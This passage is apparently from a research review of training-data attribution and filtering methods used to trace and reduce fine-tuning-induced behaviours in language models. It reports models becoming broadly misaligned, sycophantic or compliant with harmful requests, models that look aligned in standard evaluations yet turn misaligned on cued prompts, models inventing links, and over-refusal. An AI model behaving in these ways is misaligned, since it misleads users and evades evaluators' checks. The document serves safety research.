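That increase combines the effect of finding harmful examples with the effect of finding the most influential ones. Selecting the top 10% to 20% removes most of the harmless half of the data, which would probably make the model more evil even if every harmful example were equally influential. Comparing the selection with a random sample of the same size from the harmful half would separate the two effects.

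Which method did best depended on the model and the trait:

| Model and trait | Main result |
|---|---|
| Qwen, evil | Concept Influence did best on all four datasets |
| Qwen, sycophancy | Projection Difference did best on opinions and medical advice; it and Concept Influence beat influence functions on all four |
| Llama, evil | Influence functions did worse than the methods that use a probe |
| Llama, sycophancy | Influence functions again did worse; Vector Filter did especially well on opinions and medical advice |

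Fine-tuning Llama on insecure code caused no misalignment, so that dataset could not test whether a ranking would reduce it.

Kowal and colleagues suggest that Projection Difference did well on sycophancy because Qwen already scored about 5 on it before fine-tuning, which makes subtracting the model's original answer more useful.

Using a single answer or averaging the five strongest made little difference to the gradient-based methods. The probe seems to matter more. In one case, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. Influence functions gave high scores to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence ranked groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highest, and nearly all of these groups' influence came from the harmful half of the data.

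Kowal and colleagues formed these groups with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that tend to respond to recognizable subjects or styles. They also removed whole groups and retrained the model. Removing groups chosen with Concept Influence again changed the evil score more than removing groups chosen with influence functions, with the largest differences when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data.

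### Where projections fail

The projection methods beat influence functions for the evil trait on opinions and medical advice, but did worse on GSM8K, where Vector Filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. In one of the wrong GSM8K solutions, "half as many" clips as 48 is 96. This mistake may help teach a model bad behavior, but nothing in the text resembles an evil character, so its activation along the probe may be no higher than a correct solution's.

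Projection Difference partly avoids this problem by comparing the wrong solution with the model's own answer. It worked better than Vector Filter on GSM8K but was less reliable than influence functions. Gradient methods can detect a connection that the activations do not show, because they estimate how learning the wrong solution would change the weights and how that change would affect other answers.

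A probe can also fail even when its subject is close to the behavior. Epifano built a direction for a "reckless advisor" and showed that adding it to a model's activations made the model more reckless. But the direction separated bad medical advice from ordinary chat only weakly, with an AUC of 0.615 (chance is 0.5). It mostly tracked confident, concrete instructions, which good answers also contain. A direction that controls a behavior may therefore be poor at identifying the training examples that teach it.

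In the timing test described earlier, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, about as long as influence functions and far longer than either projection method. This excludes the time needed to compute the inverse curvature, so the real gap with the projection methods is larger. The projection methods can also score data before fine-tuning begins, since they only need the original model.

### Filtering OpenAssistant conversations

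Kowal and colleagues also tested the methods on OpenAssistant, a dataset that was not designed to cause misalignment. It contains over 10,000 branching conversations written by people, and roughly 2% to 3% of the content is toxic. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the English part and tried to keep the model safe without making it worse at following instructions. They chose this model because the newer Qwen2.5 already followed instructions well before fine-tuning.

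For this test, they ranked all the examples by their estimated contribution to the evil trait and trained the model on the safest ones. MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversations, measured how well the model followed instructions.

| Training data | Evil score | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.5 | 38 |
| All English conversations | about 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5% by Vector Filter | 0.8 | 67 |

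Training on the safest 5% of the data gave the full improvement in following instructions while avoiding most of the increase in the evil score. Vector Filter performed best overall. Concept Influence did slightly worse than influence functions on very small selections, though the error bars overlapped, and better on selections of more than 10% of the data.

The table does not show how much of the benefit came from choosing safe examples. Training on only 5% of the data changes the model less, so a model trained on a random 5% might also have a lower evil score than one trained on the full dataset. The increase from 0.5 to 2.3 is small on a scale of 100, so the experiment is a weaker test of safety than those on deliberately harmful data. It is stronger evidence that filtering need not harm the model's general abilities than it is about safety.

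### Finding harmful examples and ranking them

Removing harmful examples has little effect if enough of them remain. When Epifano removed a random half of the bad advice from the mixture of medical advice and ordinary chat, the misalignment rate fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%. A method has to find nearly all of the harmful examples, or the ones with the most effect, to get a large drop from a mixture like this.

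A safety classifier or judge is good at finding nearly all of the bad examples in a dataset. Suppose a dataset has 5,900 bad examples and 5,900 good ones, and the experimenters delete the half with the highest scores. If the scores of good and bad examples follow two equally wide bell curves, a method with EK-FAC's AUC of 0.9171 would miss about 960 bad examples, and one with WildGuard's AUC of 0.9998 would miss about 36. This helps explain why a judge did much better than EK-FAC when Rosser and Lee removed half of a mixture of risky financial advice and ordinary chat.

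Influence scores have an advantage when the experimenters can remove only some of the harmful examples, because they can rank the most damaging ones highest. In Paulo and colleagues' mixture, removing a fifth of the data left at least three fifths of the bad advice in place, and EK-FAC did slightly better than WildGuard despite its mistakes. When Jiao and colleagues removed 30 examples, LESS lowered the harm rate more than WildGuard did, which fits the same explanation. When all the examples are harmful, only the differences in their effects matter.

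The advantage is not guaranteed, however. Epifano tested whether attribution could predict how removing groups of 685 rows from the medical mixture would change the log-likelihood of 71 misaligned answers. On the ten groups used to develop the methods, the best method had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the measured changes. On 20 new random groups, its correlation was −0.05, and no method did clearly better than random scores.

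The result shows the risk of choosing a method and testing it on the same groups, but it is weaker evidence about removing top-ranked examples. Six of the development groups were slices of an earlier gradient ranking, so they differed much more than random groups would. A random group contains about 342 harmful rows, usually give or take 13. Even the true labels correlated at just 0.04 with the changes in the new groups. Also, 67 of the 71 target answers were to a single question about gender roles, so they are a narrow stand-in for emergent misalignment.

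In the same experiment, a judge that read the rows was more precise than Epifano's chosen attribution method. The judge chose 684 harmful rows, whereas 159 of the 685 rows that the method ranked highest were ordinary chat. A judge is therefore the natural first choice for a dataset with an obvious harmful part, while gradient-based scores are more useful for finding differences within that part.

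### What the misalignment rates leave out

Filtering may lower the behavior rate on the usual prompts without making a model safer in general. *Conditional misalignment* reports that models trained on a mixture of harmful and harmless data can look aligned in standard evaluations but become broadly misaligned when a prompt contains cues from the harmful data. Filtering a half-harmful dataset also changes the proportion of harmless data, so it could hide the behavior in the same way. Testing the retrained models on prompts that resemble the removed examples would help check this.

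The rates are also hard to compare between studies. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that lengthening the evaluation prompts substantially changed the measured misalignment of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Two selections tested on the same prompts can still be compared, but the 45% rate depends on those prompts as well as the model.

Paulo et al. and Kowal et al. both tested emergent misalignment using short LoRA runs on small datasets, with models of at most 14 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning on a larger, more varied dataset might spread the effect over more examples. The experimenters also knew that the dataset contained the cause of the behavior. A developer investigating an unexpected behavior would not know this, and every method ranks some fifth of the examples highest even when the cause is outside the dataset.

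### Why some bad advice matters more

The career advice with the highest influence scores looks different from the advice with the lowest. One top-ranked answer tells someone returning to work to explain a career gap by claiming to have been "working undercover for an intelligence agency." Another tells a mobile developer who wants to do research to wait for an invitation to lead a team at NASA. A bottom-ranked answer advises a business analyst to prepare for a sales job by reading about negotiation and practicing sales pitches with friends. Another recommends a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience.

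These examples suggest that absurd advice has more effect than mildly unhelpful advice. Paulo and colleagues tested this by having a judge grade the examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Overconfidence and wrongness correlated moderately with influence. But training on examples chosen by these grades changed the misalignment rate less than training on examples chosen by influence, so the grades do not capture everything that the influence scores do.

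Wang and colleagues found the opposite tendency when they compared whole datasets. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment in GPT-4o than obviously wrong advice. Their grading may partly explain this, because they counted absurd or satirical answers as incoherent, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave such answers more often. Comparing datasets also differs from comparing examples within one, where an absurd training answer may have a large effect partly because the answers around it are milder.

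The effect of an example may also depend on the question it answers. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* found that misalignment appears more readily when the training and evaluation prompts have a similar underlying structure, and when the prompts leave more room for coherent harmful answers. Many of the career questions and many of the evaluation prompts ask for advice about what to do next. That could explain why the career data causes misalignment at all, but not why its examples differ so much in their effect, because the top-ranked and bottom-ranked questions are almost interchangeable. Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation for the difference.

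## Changing what top-ranked examples teach

Deleting a document or doubling its weight changes how strongly it affects the model. Experimenters can also change what the document teaches by swapping the accepted and rejected answers in a preference pair, replacing the response to a prompt, or training the model to avoid particular tokens. They then retrain and measure the behavior rate as in a removal test.

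Such edits often change a behavior much more than deletion does, so they appeal to developers who want to fix a model. But they are weaker evidence about the ranking than deletion is, because much of the effect comes from the new content.

### What an edit tests

An influence score estimates the effect of changing a document's weight. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, derive a separate estimate for replacing a document z with an edited version z′:

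predicted change in f = [score(z′) − score(z)] / N

The effect of replacing an example depends on the replacement's score as well as the original's. Suppose a method gives a flattering answer a score of 2 when its true score is 0, and the experimenters replace it with a blunt answer whose score is −10. The measurement function falls by 10/N. It would have fallen by 12/N if the original score had been right, so a large fall is almost no evidence that the original score was right.

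Making the same edit to an equal number of random documents shows how much of the effect doesn't depend on the ranking. If editing the selected documents produces a larger change, the ranking has found good places to make the edit. The original scores could still be wrong, because the larger change can come from either the original answers or their replacements. For example, the ranking may favor questions that resemble the test prompts. Blunt answers to those questions might score −10 and blunt answers to random questions −4, even if none of the original answers had any effect.

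A label swap in DPO is a better test than most edits, because the edited pair's score depends directly on the original pair's. Let m be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the accepted answer relative to the rejected one, multiplied by a constant that sets the strength of DPO. Then

loss = −log σ(m), and after the swap, loss = −log σ(−m)

The gradients of these losses point in opposite directions, with weights of σ(−m) and σ(m), which gives

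predicted effect of swapping = (1 + eᵐ) × predicted effect of removing

When training starts, m is 0 and a swap has twice the effect of a removal. For a pair the model has learned well, with m = 3, a swap has 21 times the effect. The predicted direction is the same for swaps and removals, so swapping tests whether the scores have the right sign. It tests their size less well because it gives extra weight to pairs the model has already learned.

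Changing labels also has a larger effect than deleting examples in ordinary text classifiers. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) searched for small sets of training examples that would reverse a classifier's prediction if relabeled or removed. On a loan dataset, the relabeled sets averaged 67 examples, while the removed sets averaged 440 or 965, depending on the removal algorithm.

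### Swapping preference labels

Goodfire studied a harmful behavior that nobody had deliberately put into the training data. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2 7B refuses certain harmful requests. After DPO on 378,000 preference pairs, it often complies with them if they include a formatting instruction, but still refuses them without one. The effect is stronger in the 32B model.

To build the probe, Goodfire had another model write 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 that drew harmful answers only from the DPO model, and only with a formatting instruction. The probe is the average difference between the activations for the DPO model's answers and those for the earlier model's answers. Adding it to the earlier model's activations made that model comply too, but only when the request included a formatting instruction.

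Ranking the training pairs by cosine similarity to this probe put pairs that reward compliance at the top and pairs that reward refusal at the bottom. Goodfire compared the probe with three other selections:

- **Random:** pairs drawn by chance.
- **Judge:** GPT-5-mini graded the toxicity of both answers, and the ranking used the difference.
- **Gradients:** a version of LESS adapted to DPO, with the same 150 requests as examples.

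Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful answers by 63%, more than any other selection did. Swapping the labels of these pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%. These are proportional reductions, so a harmful-answer rate of 30% would fall to about 11% after removal and 7% after swapping.

At the smallest removal size, both the judge and LESS reduced the behavior more than the probe did. One possible reason is that the probe's highest-ranked pairs are too alike. The top five are all requests for crude or mocking humor, and deleting many such pairs may leave other sources of the behavior in place.

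Scoring the full dataset cost about $30 in computing with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes building the probe, for which Goodfire sampled 100 answers to each of the 8,000 requests from each model, both with and without the formatting instruction, and had GPT-5-mini grade all 3.2 million answers. LESS relied on the same 150 requests, but the judge did not need them, so a fair comparison with the judge would include the cost of building the probe.

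Another weakness in the evidence for the swap is that Goodfire describes a random control for removal but none for swapping. The control matters because DPO created the behavior, so anything that weakens DPO may bring back the refusals. Swapping 30,000 random pairs would cancel much of what a similar number of other pairs teach. The other rankings partly make up for the missing control, since swapping the pairs selected by the judge or LESS had a smaller effect than swapping those selected by the probe.

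Swapping also slightly lowered GSM8K scores, and the drop grew with the number of swapped pairs. Removal had no noticeable effect on GSM8K scores. Both interventions made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

### Dropping whole sources

A pool of 20 language models wrote the answers in this preference dataset, so Goodfire also tested whether some of them contributed more to the behavior than others. For each ranking, it found the four models whose accepted answers were most likely to be in the top 3,000, then dropped every pair in which either answer came from one of those four. At best, this reduced harmful answers by 84%, with no significant change on GSM8K.

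The 84% figure is hard to compare with the 63% and 78%. If the 20 models contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would contain an answer from at least one of any four models, so the intervention would delete about 139,000 pairs instead of 30,000. The 84% is also the best result from four rankings Goodfire tried, each of which picked a different set of models. The best ranking came from a variant of the probe method that compares each pair with all 150 requests separately and takes the highest similarity. Dropping four randomly chosen models would show how much of the reduction depends on which models are dropped.

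### Rewriting responses

Luo and colleagues tested changes of weight and changes of content on the same examples. They fine-tuned four models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters on 64,000 instruction-tuning examples. They ranked these by their EK-FAC influence on abstention and took 1,600 examples, or 2.5%, from each end of the ranking. For each set, they tried four interventions:

- **Deletion:** remove the examples.
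- **Double weight:** count each example's loss twice.
- **Aligned rewriting:** keep the question and replace the response with one of 80 stock sentences declining to answer.
- **Opposed rewriting:** keep the question and replace the response with one of 20 stock sentences agreeing to help.

They applied the same interventions to random sets of equal size. Every run started from the same base model and used the same data order.

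Neither deleting examples nor doubling their weight consistently moved abstention in the direction the scores predicted. The effects were weak, unstable during training, and sometimes opposite to the prediction. Changing the weight by other factors or selecting 1.25% or 5% of the data did not help.

Rewriting had much larger effects in both directions, and the effects grew with the number of rewritten examples. The table shows the results of aligned rewriting. Each cell gives recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains), then precision (the share of its abstentions that are justified).

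| Model | Original data | Random rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% / 66.3% | 38.5% / 66.3% | 43.0% / 63.1% | 49.0% / 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5% / 74.6% | 47.6% / 67.2% | 56.1% / 69.4% | 63.2% / 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% / 72.5% | 47.5% / 72.3% | 62.8% / 66.0% | 49.3% / 71.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% / 77.0% | 50.2% / 72.7% | 59.7% / 70.7% | 63.3% / 67.7% |

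Rewriting either end of the ranking raised recall 2 to 16 points more than rewriting random examples did. Accuracy over all the questions stayed within 1.5 points of its original value in every case, so the extra justified abstentions came with a similar number of unjustified ones. Luo and colleagues describe the loss of precision as minor, but the models mostly became more willing to abstain without getting much better at judging when to.

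The change was fairly specific to the target behavior. Abstention rose most on questions with no known answer or a false premise, the two kinds that made up most of the scoring examples. On questions that lacked necessary context, rewriting the selected examples often had less effect than rewriting random ones.

### What the rewriting results say about the scores

The scores predict that top-ranked and bottom-ranked examples have opposite effects on abstention, but rewriting either set in the same way moved the abstention rate in the same direction. Under aligned rewriting, selecting examples by absolute score worked about as well as selecting them by signed score. The experiment therefore supports the view that the scores identify questions relevant to abstention, but it does not confirm that a score's sign predicts whether the original response encourages or discourages abstention.

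The original response still affects how much an edit can change. In three of the four models, aligned rewriting worked best on the bottom-ranked examples, many of which give a confident answer where the response should be "I don't know." When Luo and colleagues recomputed the scores with the new responses, the scores of these examples shifted most, from negative to positive.

A probe for unanswerable questions illustrates the same point. Examples chosen by this probe did about as well as influence-selected ones when the new responses discouraged abstention, but much worse when the new responses encouraged it, probably because many of their original responses already declined to answer.

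On the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, Luo and colleagues compared influence scores with other selection methods, including TRAK, gradient similarity and training loss. Influence scores produced the largest lasting effects, but none of the alternatives selected examples from their text alone. A judge that picked out unanswerable questions with confident answers might do just as well, and it would be the natural control for this behavior.

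The weak results for deletion also have more than one possible explanation. The scores may be wrong, or the selected examples may teach too little for removing them from a set of 64,000 to matter. Deletion can remove only what an example already teaches, while aligned rewriting can add as many as 1,600 new examples of abstention.

### Rewriting for safety refusal

The same researchers repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 7B with refusal of harmful requests as the target behavior. The table shows scores on two of their safety benchmarks and on XSTest, which they use to measure over-refusal. Higher is better in every column.

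| Intervention | Examples | WildJailbreak, harmful requests | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 79.2 | 84.1 | 51.6 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Top-ranked | 88.0 | 85.9 | 25.2 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Bottom-ranked | 83.1 | 83.8 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Random | 79.5 | 84.4 | 50.4 |
| Rewritten to comply | Top-ranked | 33.4 | 41.6 | 25.2 |
| Rewritten to comply | Bottom-ranked | 47.1 | 58.4 | 42.0 |
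| Rewritten to comply | Random | 34.6 | 63.1 | 44.4 |
| Double weight | Top-ranked | 77.9 | 81.6 | 53.6 |
| Double weight | Bottom-ranked | 78.4 | 86.3 | 54.4 |
| Double weight | Random | 79.3 | 85.3 | 52.4 |
| Deleted | Top-ranked | 78.4 | 82.5 | 47.2 |
| Deleted | Bottom-ranked | 78.4 | 82.5 | 51.6 |
| Deleted | Random | 76.3 | 80.6 | 60.0 |

On WildJailbreak, rewriting the top-ranked examples to comply lowered the score from 79.2 to 33.4, but rewriting random examples lowered it almost as much, to 34.6. The large drop alone is therefore not strong support for the ranking. Rewriting the bottom-ranked examples had less effect than rewriting random ones. On HarmBench, rewriting the top-ranked examples had an effect more than 20 points larger than rewriting random ones.

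Changing the weight of the top-ranked examples again did not have the effects that the attribution scores predicted. Doubling their weight should have strengthened refusal, but both safety scores fell slightly. Deleting them lowered the safety scores less than deleting random examples did.

Rewriting the top-ranked examples to refuse cut the XSTest score in half, while rewriting random examples hardly changed it. Luo and colleagues attribute this to over-refusal, and suggest that their example answers represented refusal too broadly. However, rewriting responses to comply also lowered the score, so XSTest may be a poor measure of over-refusal here. In that case, the score may have fallen because the model learned to promise help without answering the request, as the stock compliant sentences do.

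### Scoring and penalizing tokens

The edits so far apply to whole responses, but a long web page may contain only one harmful sentence. In *IF-Guide*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tried to reduce toxic language by deleting whole documents. They trained Pythia-160M from scratch on a billion tokens of web text and scored each document by its influence on the probability of toxic continuations. Deleting up to a tenth of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%.

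They blame two features of the scores. Dilution, which Yu and colleagues also found, can hide a short toxic passage in a long document. Common tokens such as "the" can also get high scores, because they help the model predict any text, including toxic text.

Their method, IF-Guide, therefore scores each token separately and subtracts its influence on harmless continuations:

token score = −(∇f_toxic − ∇f_harmless)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(token)

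Here f_toxic and f_harmless are the average log-likelihoods of toxic and harmless continuations. Selecting the highest-scoring tokens directly still worked badly, so the researchers favored documents that contain many tokens from the top 1%. They selected these tokens and their immediate neighbors, up to 2% of the tokens in the training set.

They then changed the training loss:

loss = −Σ log p(other tokens) + λ × Σ log p(selected tokens)

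With λ = 0, the selected tokens stay in the model's context, but the model does not learn to predict them. With λ = 1, training makes them less probable. With λ above 1, training became unstable and the models repeated tokens indefinitely.

To measure toxicity, Coalson and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and calculated the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. This share is much higher than the behavior rate, which is the share of all continuations that are toxic. If every prompt were equally likely to produce a toxic continuation, a share of 57.5% would correspond to a behavior rate of about 3.4%.

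Across four models with up to about a billion parameters, the method cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4, and the average toxicity score of the worst continuation by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5. Fluency fell slightly for the smallest model and more for the others. Perplexity rose from 25.8 to 26.8 for Pythia-160M and from 17.8 to 23.0 for Llama 3.2 1B.

### Separating the selection from the penalty

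Coalson and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately on Pythia-410M, which helps show where the reduction comes from.

| Selection | Treatment | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 57.5% | 20.8 |
| Documents flagged by a toxicity classifier | Replaced with clean text | 33.4% | 20.6 |
| IF-Guide's tokens | Left out of the loss | 26.3% | 20.8 |
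| Highest plain influence scores | Penalty | 43.4% | 21.0 |
| Text flagged by a toxicity classifier | Penalty | 21.1% | 88.4 |
| IF-Guide's tokens | Penalty | 8.5% | 21.9 |

IF-Guide's token selection and its penalty both contribute to the reduction. Leaving the selected tokens out of the loss alone more than halved the share, and adding the penalty reduced it by another two thirds. With the same penalty, tokens chosen by plain influence scores gave a much smaller reduction. The classifier is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it flags whole sequences, so the penalty also applies to many harmless tokens and ruins the model's fluency.

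The table has no row for penalizing random tokens. Such a row would show whether the penalty reduces toxicity by disrupting the model in general. Perplexity changes little, though, so general disruption is unlikely to explain much of IF-Guide's effect.

Even a large drop in toxicity under the penalty does not show that the selected tokens caused the toxicity. Coalson and colleagues also applied IF-Guide to fully trained Pythia models with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters, by continuing to train them on the same web text with the penalty. Toxicity fell by even larger factors than in the smaller models. But these two models had originally learned from a different corpus, so much of their toxicity must have come from other text, and the penalty taught them to avoid a kind of language regardless of where they had learned it.

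An experiment on Pythia-1B's activations supports this reading. The researchers computed a direction that separates toxic from harmless prompts and subtracted it from the final-layer activations. Subtracting it made the ordinary model less toxic but made the IF-Guide model produce toxic text for every prompt. The penalty had apparently taught the model to suppress toxic language, which deletion would not do.

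The exact choice of tokens also seems to matter fairly little. When different models computed the scores, their selections shared only about 45% of their tokens on average but reduced toxicity by similar amounts. A small model can therefore score tokens for a larger one, but the success of one selection is not evidence that its tokens matter more than those in another.

### Behaviors that resist editing

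Token-level edits suit behaviors that depend on particular words. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in the fine-tuning and preference data of Llama 3.1 8B by changing 5% of each dataset, then tried to stop the model from learning these traits. Leaving the relevant tokens out of preference training worked well for local features such as formatting, but was less reliable than three alternatives for broad traits.

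One of the alternatives was to subtract a score for the trait from the reward that preference training assigns to each answer. Another was to add a prompt that asks for the trait during training. The trait can then become tied to the prompt, so the model is less likely to show it when the prompt is absent. The last was to shift the model's activations toward the trait during training, so that the weights need to change less.

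These methods also have limits on behaviors that nobody planted. In Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which describes the same project, preference training made models invent web links when users asked for resources on sensitive topics and praise users who asked nonsensical physics questions. The researchers traced both behaviors to specific clusters of training pairs, but the interventions only partly reduced the invented links and could not fully remove the praise. The researchers propose rewriting the responsible data next.

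## Results on broad assistant behaviors

Ordinary fine-tuning data has no planted set of harmful examples, but a developer may still want to know where a model picked up a habit such as presenting both sides of every question. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, tried to remove seven such habits by deleting top-ranked documents, but only refusal clearly changed.

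### A small copy of OLMo 3

OLMo 3 goes through pretraining, mid-training on 100 billion tokens of more selectively chosen text, and then supervised fine-tuning. Repeating the full fine-tuning for every deletion would take too much compute, so Rosser and Lee instead took the 7-billion-parameter model after mid-training and trained it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample with the same mix of categories as the full dataset. They left out examples longer than 8,192 tokens.

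The resulting model learned the format well. It marked the end of its reasoning in 98% of answers, compared with 54% for the mid-trained model. But it was a poor assistant. A judge rated 49% of its answers as usable, compared with 14.5% for the mid-trained model and 98% for the published fine-tuned model.

The seven behaviors all differed between the fine-tuned and mid-trained models:

- **Bold formatting:** using bold text and other structured formatting.
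- **Both sides:** answering in the style of "on the one hand… on the other hand."
- **Ethical frameworks:** referring to theories such as utilitarianism.
- **Liberal lean:** giving more politically liberal answers.
- **China-friendly:** giving answers closer to the Chinese Communist Party's positions.
- **Validating feelings:** telling users that their feelings are valid.
- **Refusal:** declining potentially harmful requests and trying to redirect the user.

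For each behavior, they wrote 100 questions and a rubric, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers.

### Four families of rankings

The gradient-based method was EK-FAC. The probe was a logistic regression trained to separate the activations of answers that strongly showed the behavior from those of answers that strongly lacked it, all written by a larger OLMo model. The activation method measured how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on questions that draw out the behavior, then looked for training documents with a similar shift. For the last method, Gemini 3 Flash graded every document from −5 to 5.

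The judge's instructions may have suited some behaviors poorly. For every behavior, the judge had to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference, hedging and uncritical reasoning; only the rubric changed. Hedging is clearly related to both-sides answers, but none of these signs has much to do with bold text. Rosser and Lee chose the instructions by comparing the resulting grades on 100 documents with those of Claude Opus 4.6, not with measured training effects.

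### Deleting a tenth or a quarter

Rosser and Lee deleted the top 10% of documents for each behavior and method, and then the top 25%, retraining from the mid-trained model each time and comparing the results with random deletion. Most deletions had little effect and did no better than random ones, and some did worse. The probe and the judge were the most effective methods for refusal.

Deleting the probe's top documents for ethical frameworks greatly reduced that behavior, but the effect was not specific to it. The retrained model also scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviors, apparently because the fine-tuning had failed to turn it into an assistant.

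The result for validating feelings is the most surprising. Only 50 of the 25,000 documents (about 0.2%) contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern." Deleting 2,500 top-ranked documents could have removed all 50, yet the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. Deleting just those 50 documents, or the roughly 300 that contain "feeling," would show whether the rankings had missed them.

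The experimenters also deleted progressively more of the documents that the judge ranked highest for both-sides answers. These answers became rarer, but deleting random documents reduced them just as much. They ran this test for only one behavior and one method because each curve took over two hours to produce.

### The risky-finance control

To check that their methods could work, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture causes emergent misalignment, while training on the harmless conversations alone does not. They used each ranking to choose half of the mixture to delete, retrained, and sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions.

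| Deleted examples | Misalignment rate | Risky examples left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 6,000 |
| Random half | 13.9% | 2,981 |
| Top half by EK-FAC | 12.2% | 1,751 |
| Top half by activations | 6.1% | 1,942 |
| Top half by probe | 2.7% | 1,417 |
| Top half by judge | 0.0% | 163 |
| All risky examples, using the labels | 0.0% | 0 |

The judge and the probe clearly work here, so a bug in the deletion or retraining code is unlikely to explain their failures elsewhere. EK-FAC beats random deletion by only about one standard error, even if all 800 answers per model count as independent. Because it hardly passed this easier test, its failure on the broad behaviors is weak evidence about those behaviors.

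Filtering with the activation method left more risky examples in the data than filtering with EK-FAC, but resulted in half the misalignment rate. As in the earlier toxicity-filtering tests, finding more of the bad examples did not guarantee a larger drop in the bad behavior.

The control cannot show that the methods would find the documents behind a broad behavior, because half of the mixture was visibly bad and the experimenters deleted as many documents as there were bad ones. The top 10% of this mixture would be only 1,200 documents, so deleting them would leave 4,800 risky examples even if the ranking were perfect. A closer control would plant a behavior in 1% or 2% of the ordinary fine-tuning data and then delete the top 10%.

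The refusal test partly fills this gap because it used the same model, training data and deletion sizes as the six failures. The documents that teach refusal are probably few and easy to recognize. When Google DeepMind drew 10,000 random prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data for a related study, only 210 had a refusal in either OLMo's training answer or Gemini's. If refusals are about as common in Rosser and Lee's sample, deleting a tenth of the documents could remove nearly all of them.

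### Training on code or reasoning alone

If a small set of documents taught a behavior, a model trained without those documents should not show it. Rosser and Lee trained one copy of the mid-trained model only on coding problems and another only on reasoning and science problems. Both-sides answers, the liberal lean and most of the other behaviors appeared anyway. Bold formatting and validating feelings were less prominent, and refusal did not increase.

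They then added the top 25% of refusal documents, as ranked by the judge or the probe, to the coding data. The resulting model refused more often than the one trained with the top 10% deleted. Together with the removal result, this is good evidence that refusal depends on documents the rankings can identify, although the paper describes no random control for the added documents.

The coding result explains how removal could fail for the other behaviors even when the ranking is good, because the deleted documents may be redundant. It does not show why coding data is enough. The coding answers might subtly teach the behavior, or they might only make the model act as an assistant that already has the behavior.

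### Removing bold text

Researchers can find bold formatting in training documents without ranking them, because double asterisks mark it in the text. Rosser and Lee removed these asterisks from the training data and retrained the model, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall.

This is harder to explain than a failed deletion because removing a document's bold marks, unlike deleting the document, trains the model to write the same words without them. Thousands of such examples should make bold text less likely even if the model had learned to use it during mid-training.

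A reader who tried a quick replication with Claude got a different result. Removing bold text from the right data reduced the behavior, but removing it only from the coding data did not. The reader says the original experiment changed only the coding data, whereas the post describes removing every bold mark in the training data. If the reader is right, the model could still have learned the behavior from the other documents.

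The reader also could not reproduce the original gap in bold text use between the two models (29% of answers before fine-tuning, 96% after). In the replication, the mid-trained model already used bold text in 69% of answers when the prompts followed the standard chat format. The reader suggested that different test questions might explain the discrepancy, warned that the replication could contain subtle errors, and asked for the original code. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the bold experiment is weak evidence that fine-tuning data cannot control formatting.

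### What the model could already do

Rosser and Lee favor the explanation that fine-tuning mostly brings out behaviors the mid-trained model already has. The mid-trained model often strays from the question, so it may score low on a behavior because it gives no proper answer, rather than because it would answer differently. They tested this explanation in three ways.

Two separate changes brought the mid-trained model's results closer to the fine-tuned model's and closed the gap for some behaviors. One began the model's reasoning with "Okay," as many of its own reasoning traces do, and the other counted only the answers that a judge rated as usable. A gap remained for bold formatting, validating feelings and refusal, and the "Okay" opening did not increase refusals.

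For the third test, they took answers from the published fine-tuned model, cut them off just before the behavior appeared, and had both models continue them. They concluded that fine-tuning had taught validating feelings and refusal, but that most of the other behaviors were already present before fine-tuning.

| Behavior | Deletion beats random | Training on code or reasoning only | Gap after "Okay" or filtering | Conclusion from cut-off answers |
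|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Yes | No increase | Remains | Taught |
| Validating feelings | No | Weaker | Remains | Taught |
| Bold formatting | No | Weaker | Remains | Mostly present already |
| The other four | No | Appears | Mostly closes | Mostly present already |

The cut-off test probably makes the models look more alike than they are. The opening of an answer can strongly suggest what comes next, so a model that completes "on the one hand" with a second side might rarely begin an answer that way itself. The test shows that the mid-trained model can produce the behavior when given a suitable opening, but it doesn't measure how often the model would do so without one.

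The content of OLMo 3's mid-training data makes the explanation plausible. About 8% of its 100 billion tokens are reasoning traces and another 6% are instruction data, including Tulu 3, which the developers later reused for fine-tuning. Together these make up over 14 billion tokens, while 25,000 examples of at most 8,192 tokens each contain no more than about 0.2 billion. In a reply to the study, O'Brien, of the safety lab Geodesic Research, similarly noted that much of the mid-training data resembles the final fine-tuning data and that the two stages are becoming harder to distinguish.

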